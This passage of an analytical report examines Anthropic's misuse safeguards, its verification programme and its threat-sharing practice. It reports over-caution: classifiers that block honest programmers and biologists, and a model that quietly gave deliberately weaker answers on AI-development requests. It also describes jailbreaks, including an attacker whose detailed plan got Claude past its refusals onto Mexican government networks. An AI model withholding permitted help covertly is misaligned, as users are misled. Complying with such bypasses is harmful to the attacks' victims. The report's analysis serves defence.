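| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding malware from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, spreading through a network | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
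| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, reading logs, analysing malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some work in the lower two rows. It calls this the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If the classifiers blocked only requests that look clearly harmful, slightly disguised harmful requests would get through. A wide margin blocks those too, but it also blocks requests from many honest programmers.

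In early tests with the classifiers on, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tasks, though nobody in that test tried to get around the classifiers. Outside hackers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. One of Anthropic's partners sent single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. The actors in the real cases, however, seldom relied on a single request.

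The US government placed export controls on both models three days after Fable went on sale. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July.

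Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These results are good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little extra help. They also mean that Fable had been refusing honest users some help they could get from one of Anthropic's cheapest models.

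Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that it would interrupt routine coding more often. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The dispute arose partly because nobody had agreed on how to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 with partners including Amazon. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. In one of the scale's examples, a jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today because every scanner detects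 the flaw.

Anthropic relaxed its rules on hacking with the next version, Fable 5.1, which may now search source code for unknown flaws but not write exploits for them. *Made with Fable 5.1* promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer interruptions per session from these safeguards. Some of that reduction comes from the rule change, so the figure doesn't show that the classifiers make 60% fewer mistakes on the same rules. According to the model's system card, a safety document, the safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5, and Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity.

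### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving about 50 participants access to its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic did not yet have the safeguards for a general release. The participants were to find and fix flaws in important software before criminals got models of similar ability.

In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). New members had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. By then, participants had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding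 its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026). The number of flaws repaired would better measure the project's success, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it.

Restricted release gives Anthropic fewer users to monitor, but unauthorized users can still get in. The Discord group that reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview in April used a route meant for legitimate users.

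Anthropic has also tried giving people the model's results without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers can't ask Mythos for an exploit because the product doesn't let them type requests. Someone who had stolen the code could still use the list, but this arrangement leaves much less room for misuse than open conversation.

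Anthropic influences which security companies get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and that their advantage now also depends on access to models. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of American organisations could use it, so people defending hospitals in other countries, which criminals also attack, had to wait.

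### The Cyber Verification Program

Most security professionals aren't in Glasswing. They can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes the hacking safeguards for approved users and leaves the others, such as those for biology, in place. It had one level of access until October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now lists three, all of which include recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

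| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing, background checks, secure devices |
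| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, and a review together with the US government |

Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence that is hard to fake. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A company's own team can use security certificates and a redacted report of an earlier test. Anthropic would rather check a public registry itself than rely on screenshots or LinkedIn profiles.

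This improves on 2025, when the extortionist and the Chinese espionage group got Claude's help just by claiming to be security testers. The evidence now comes from outside the conversation, but it only shows that a team does legitimate work and doesn't establish that each job is legitimate. An in-house team confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance, and Anthropic largely has to trust the team on this.

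Some criminals may also have legitimate credentials, like the suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) from victims. Bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access as individuals, but they have to show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. These checks should deter many criminals, though the hackers who attacked 30 AI companies had already learned to hijack other businesses' identity checks.

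Anthropic therefore continues to monitor people after granting them access. It keeps their conversations by default, and staff can review automated alerts. Every tier forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and anything with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion. Organisations exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for their internal work. If one of them, or an intruder in its systems, misuses the model, investigators may have very little to examine.

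Defense Access also guards against the use of stolen API keys. It currently permits only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will permit none. A thief who finds an old key in public code should then not be able to get the relaxed safeguards with it.

### Complaints about refusals

Approved users can still have requests blocked. In an email that the customer Fintable (2026) posted, Anthropic's Safeguards team told an approved user that some blocks might be false alarms and offered a form for reporting them. The team added that ransomware development stays blocked for everyone. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a critical essay, compares the programme to a bank's checks on its customers and questions whether Anthropic wants safety or legal protection.

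Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, but says heavy demand is delaying Red Team Access decisions. The delay can be a problem for a small testing firm with a contract to fulfil. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

The angriest complaints were about a restriction that users couldn't see. Hours after Fable 5's launch, AI researchers noticed in its 319-page system card that Fable would quietly give weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. Fortune (2026) explained that a user could receive a deliberately poor answer and take it for Fable's best. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that the restriction would widen the gap between independent researchers and Anthropic's own teams, which didn't face it.

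Anthropic backed down within about a day. According to Silicon Canals, a spokesperson told The Register that the safeguards had been too strict. Users would now see a notice when Fable passed such a request to Opus 4.8, and software using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. Hiding a restriction makes it harder for attackers to learn how to avoid it, but it also gives users reason to doubt every answer, including those that Fable hasn't weakened.

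Biologists complained because Fable 5 initially sent almost all their questions to a weaker model. Anthropic replied that it had done this on purpose, because otherwise it would have had to delay Fable for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. This was a reasonable choice for most customers, but biologists bore nearly all of the burden.

A mistaken ban does more harm than a mistaken refusal because the user loses access to the whole service. A ban can also affect people whose requests were harmless, perhaps including the other customers on the orthopoxvirus scientist's shared account. Those customers had broken the rules by using a reseller, but their requests may not have broken any.

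### Where blocked users go

Anthropic's strongest evidence that its safeguards work is that it found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026. But Fable was public for only about 65 days of that period, which is a short time in which to find careful attackers, given that one group used Claude against Vietnamese targets for nine months. Mythos was available for longer, but only to selected organisations, which one would expect to behave well.

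Anthropic also can't count misuse it didn't notice. An actor who splits an attack into ordinary programming tasks might get past the classifiers and the later monitoring. The 30-day retention rule for these models makes that less likely, because investigators can recheck earlier conversations when they learn of a new technique. The finding is therefore good evidence that nobody was openly using Fable for large-scale hacking, but weaker evidence that nobody was doing so covertly.

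Zhipu's retreat from Fable is more convincing evidence, because Zhipu is a capable and well-funded organisation. But it turned to less protected models, as the virologists' platform did, so the safeguards protected Fable without ending the campaign.

Blocking an attacker is still useful even if the attacker switches to another model. The attacker loses a lot if that model is much worse, but only the time it takes to switch if it is nearly as good. Results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* suggest that the gap between Anthropic's own models can close quickly. On a test of rediscovering known software flaws, Opus 5.5, an ordinary model tested without its safeguards, scored 81.3%. That was higher than the 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic still reserved for vetted users, but lower than the 89.6% for Mythos 5.2.

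Anthropic therefore has to protect the Opus models as well. The newer ones have hacking safeguards, which the verification programme adjusts, but Opus 4.6 did not block hacking requests when Anthropic launched Fable 5. An attacker who finds the newest models too strict can switch to an older model like that for as long as Anthropic offers it. Retiring old models would prevent this, but it would disrupt customers who have built products on them and would not affect open models that attackers have already downloaded.

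## Sharing findings with governments, victims and other companies

An attacker who loses access to one model can carry on with another if the next company doesn't know what to look for. The attacker may also keep stolen passwords, rented servers and fake social media accounts, none of which Anthropic can shut down. Anthropic therefore passes on some of what its investigators learn:

| What Anthropic shares | Who can use it | What they can do with it | Weakness |
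|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators, such as domains and network addresses | Security companies, online platforms, possible victims | Block them, and search old logs for earlier contact | Attackers can replace them quickly |
| Methods | Defenders, MITRE | Watch for the same behaviour from anyone | Honest testers may behave the same way |
| Account details | AI companies, app stores, authorities | Look for the same person's other accounts | They may point to an innocent person |
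| Published case studies | Everyone | Compare cases and question the conclusions | Attackers can read them too |

Anthropic often publishes less than it shares with its partners. For the Chinese dating apps, it published the domains and servers it believed the studio controlled, but shared the publisher names and the details of how the apps evaded review only with Apple and Google. For the French agency's fake news network, it published a sample of the sites and a hosting identifier that ties all of them to one account, and offered the full list separately. Other investigators can use the identifier to look for sites Anthropic missed, at least until the agency changes its hosting.

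### Tips from outside

A tip from All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the radio propagandist in Bangui. The project's reporting also confirmed who the people in the network were. Because the tip and the confirmation came from the same investigators, they count as one outside source.

OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then searched for similar activity in Kenya and found a marketer who ordered political posts in batches of exactly 50. The tip was useful because a ban by only one company would have left the marketer free to use the other's model.

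Journalists can also supply background to a case years in advance. In February 2023, Forbidden Stories described a brochure from the surveillance company S2T, which reporters had found in leaked Colombian military files. The brochure closely matched the platform Anthropic stopped at the pilot stage in June 2026. It also described later steps that Anthropic had not seen, such as phishing people and breaking into their devices. Anthropic's evidence suggests S2T was still developing such products three years after the leak.

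### Break-ins that outsiders found first

The company Gambit Security found the Mexican government break-ins while testing new ways to watch hackers online. The attacker had left extensive conversations with Claude where anyone could read them. According to Claims Journal, the attacks began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. Gambit said the attacker stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. That is more than Mexico's population, so it can't be a count of living taxpayers.

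The attacker claimed to be earning a bug bounty. Claude questioned this when told to delete logs, replying that a real bounty hunter would document their work. The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed plan of attack. The plan got past Claude's refusals, and Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks, although it still refused some requests.

Claude's role is well established, because Anthropic confirmed that the attacker had bypassed its safeguards and said it had banned the accounts. The list of victims is less certain. Gambit named the national electoral institute and the state of Jalisco as victims, but the institute said it had found no breach and Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Gambit also had a commercial interest in the research, which it published on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

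Gambit said the attacker used ChatGPT for advice on moving through networks and on the risk of detection, but OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's systems did not classify some of the advice as a violation.

Amazon found another large operation on an attacker's unprotected server. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian speaker, or a very small group, who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The firewalls had weak passwords and no second login check. Amazon rated the attacker's skill as low to medium and found that almost every attack beyond the simplest failed. The case is therefore better evidence than most of Anthropic's own of what AI can do for a weak hacker, but it also shows that basic precautions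 can easily stop such an attacker.

Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, wrote that the attacker had used at least two commercial AI services but did not name them. The evidence that Claude was one of them comes from a separate investigation by researchers called Cyber and Ramen. According to Computing's *AI-powered hacker breaches 600 FortiGate firewalls, Amazon warns*, the researchers found folders named after Claude that contained its output and the attacker's prompts, along with signs of DeepSeek and other services. Amazon and the researchers give the same network address for the server, so they almost certainly investigated the same operation. Neither account includes confirmation from Anthropic or establishes how much of the work Claude did.

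Both discoveries depended on a careless attacker. Attackers who protect their servers will rarely be found this way, so there are probably other operations that no one has noticed. Anthropic said it investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts, which suggests but does not prove that it had not caught the attacker in the Mexican case beforehand.

Operations discovered by outsiders could help measure how many Anthropic misses. Suppose outsiders find 20 operations that used Claude, and Anthropic had already banned the accounts behind 12 of them. Its estimated detection rate would be 60%. If it had caught 300 operations altogether, the estimated total would be 500 (300 divided by 0.6), including 200 it missed. With only 20 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. The estimate would probably also be too favourable, because careless attackers are easier for everyone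 to catch. Even a rough figure would be better than none, and Anthropic could make one possible by stating whether it had already acted whenever outsiders expose a case.

### Warning the victims

A company that learns of a break-in can change its passwords, shut out the intruder and warn its customers. Anthropic notified organisations affected by the 2025 espionage campaign and worked with victims of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. Some of those thefts took only hours, so a warning would usually have come too late to save the data. It could still prevent further damage, for example if the owner of a stolen API key then cancelled it.

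It is less clear who warns a victim's customers. When thieves took data on about 200 customers of one software provider, Anthropic may have told the provider and left it to contact those customers, but Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

Anthropic also does not report warning individuals whom governments had targeted, such as the ten people a Chinese police academy user named for "control", though it may have warned some of them privately. There may be good reasons for this, since the police may be reading the mail of people in China, and a message from an American company could get them into trouble. These reasons apply much less to the diaspora journalists at the *Uyghur Post*, who have a public address and, if warned, could prepare for a campaign of false complaints.

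### Verizon and MITRE

Anthropic shares some findings to help defenders in general. Verizon's annual data breach report, for example, used Anthropic's data on banned accounts. A company can use the report to decide which defences to pay for first, but not to find out whether an attacker is in its network.

MITRE's entry on the espionage campaign is more practical because it breaks the operation into numbered steps, such as creating a hidden local account and trying stolen passwords on internal systems. A security team can check which of these steps its own monitoring would detect, even if it never received the private indicators. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic also continues to share indicators, methods and findings from its investigations with government and industry partners.

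### The Frontier Model Forum

Competing AI companies have to be careful about what they tell one another, partly because of competition law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, gives them a legal framework and a secure channel. Its members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its member companies signed a voluntary agreement, announced in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers:

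- weaknesses in models and safeguards, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, including information about the people responsible
- abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve detection, profile threat actors or test their own models. The agreement is deliberately narrow. It clearly covers the criminals who attacked 30 AI companies in four days, but probably not a marketer who writes fake political posts, so OpenAI's Kenyan tip may have gone directly from one company to the other.

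In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* judged that details of how members used the agreement were unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said in February 2026 that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, and had used the agreement to develop guidance on hacking and biology requests that could be harmless or dangerous. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but it gives no figures and names no threat actor that members caught as a result.

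The Forum plans to include other AI companies and is still exploring how to share information with governments. Until it expands, a blocked user can switch to a company that is outside the Forum and has received no information about them.

### Governments and legal duties

Anthropic seldom says which authorities it informs or what they do afterwards. It gave governments intelligence about the Iranian actor who tracked American warships and about the platform that served virologists. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory on copying, one of the few visible government responses to the kind of misuse Anthropic reports. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose personal data to assist official investigations or protect someone's safety, so it could share more than anonymous technical traces.

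Most of this sharing is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes such sharing from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. California and the European Union both have such laws, with very different reporting thresholds.

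California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

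Misuse by a customer can count, but mainly when it causes a catastrophe. Under the law, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

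None of the cases Anthropic has published clearly meets this test. People approved the main steps of the 2025 espionage campaign, and nobody has reported damage on that scale from the Mexican thefts. The weapons clause doesn't cover conventional weapons, so the Yemeni rocket project would fall outside it even if a rocket had killed hundreds of people.

The EU's AI Act is broader. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include events that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death, serious harm to health or property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, refers to incidents caused by a model's "development or use", so a customer's misuse can probably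 count.

The French hacktivist's search engine is a good candidate for such a report, because it exposed people's political opinions and health identifiers, which European law protects. But it is hard to tell how far Claude caused the harm, since the hacktivist also used older stolen data and apparently a Chinese model. Anthropic has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which calls for an initial report within 15 days of a breach of fundamental rights and within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Anthropic's September report mentions no filing under either law.

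"Incident" is also used more loosely. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents and creates no duty to report.

The Forum warns that broad legal definitions could overwhelm regulators with minor reports, and that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty. Its members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in narrow rules, but the concern is reasonable. In one year, Anthropic banned hundreds of accounts for hacking, and an agency that received a formal report on each could easily overlook the few that mattered.

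With a high threshold, by contrast, regulators hear little about attacks that nearly caused a disaster. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and considers how near-miss and voluntary reporting could work alongside mandatory reporting. Many of Anthropic's most worrying cases are near misses, including the failed rocket test and the blocked chikungunya application. California's rule would let Anthropic decide whether to report them. Even when an incident qualifies, the law keeps the company's report out of public records, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

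### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI began publishing misuse cases in February 2024, 14 months before Anthropic's first threat report. The Future of Life Institute lists seven OpenAI reports by June 2025. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group published a study, organised mainly by country, of how government hackers used Google's Gemini models. Google also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, so it can sometimes compare what an attacker asked a model with what happened on a victim's network, while Anthropic usually has to get information about the victim's network from someone else.

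Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a wider range of harms than most such reports. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence that people may have misused its platform for biological weapons development.

The three companies' counts can't be added together, because the same operation can appear in two companies' reports. They also can't be used to rank the companies' models, since a company may report more cases because it has more criminals among its users, has better investigators or is more willing to publish. Influence operations are the easiest to compare, because OpenAI also rates them on the Breakout Scale. Hacking has no shared measure, as only Anthropic uses its ARiES score.

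### Helping attackers and exposing the innocent

Publishing cases could teach other people to copy them. The firewall attacker's AI-written plans cited academic research on AI hacking agents, so Amazon thought the attacker was following the literature. But the attacker couldn't adapt when a plan failed, which suggests that reading about a method is much easier than making it work. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 might have helped others copy the group's methods, but free hacking frameworks such as PentAGI already provide much of the same software, which is far more useful to a copycat than a description.

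Explaining how investigators caught someone may be riskier. Any propagandist can now read which mistakes exposed the French agency's news sites and easily avoid them. Anthropic keeps most of its detection methods secret, which protects the methods but prevents outsiders from judging how well they work.

Sharing can also harm people who did nothing wrong. A criminal may rent a server for a month, and an honest customer may then get the same network address. AWS reduced this risk by publishing the dates it first and last saw each address in use. Account details are riskier to share because they may belong to the owner of a stolen key or to a reseller's other customers. If the Turkish company was right to blame the Malaysian accusation on a similarity of names, its case shows how a public mistake can harm an innocent party.

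Private sharing makes mistakes harder to correct. If one AI company wrongly identifies a user as a threat actor and the others act on that report, the user could lose access to most of the leading American models without learning why. The Frontier Model Forum limits how members may use shared information, but its public description of the information-sharing agreement includes no way for users to see or challenge what is shared about them.

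Voluntary disclosure also lets each company choose which failures to make public. The theft of personal data in the Mexican break-ins was one of the largest data thefts linked to Claude. It falls within the period of Anthropic's September 2026 report but is not among the case studies. Anthropic wasn't hiding it, since the company had confirmed Claude's involvement to the press in February, but anyone who relied only on its threat reports would not know about it. A short register of every serious case, listing when it was detected, who found it and when the ban was imposed, would fill such gaps without revealing much that an attacker could use.
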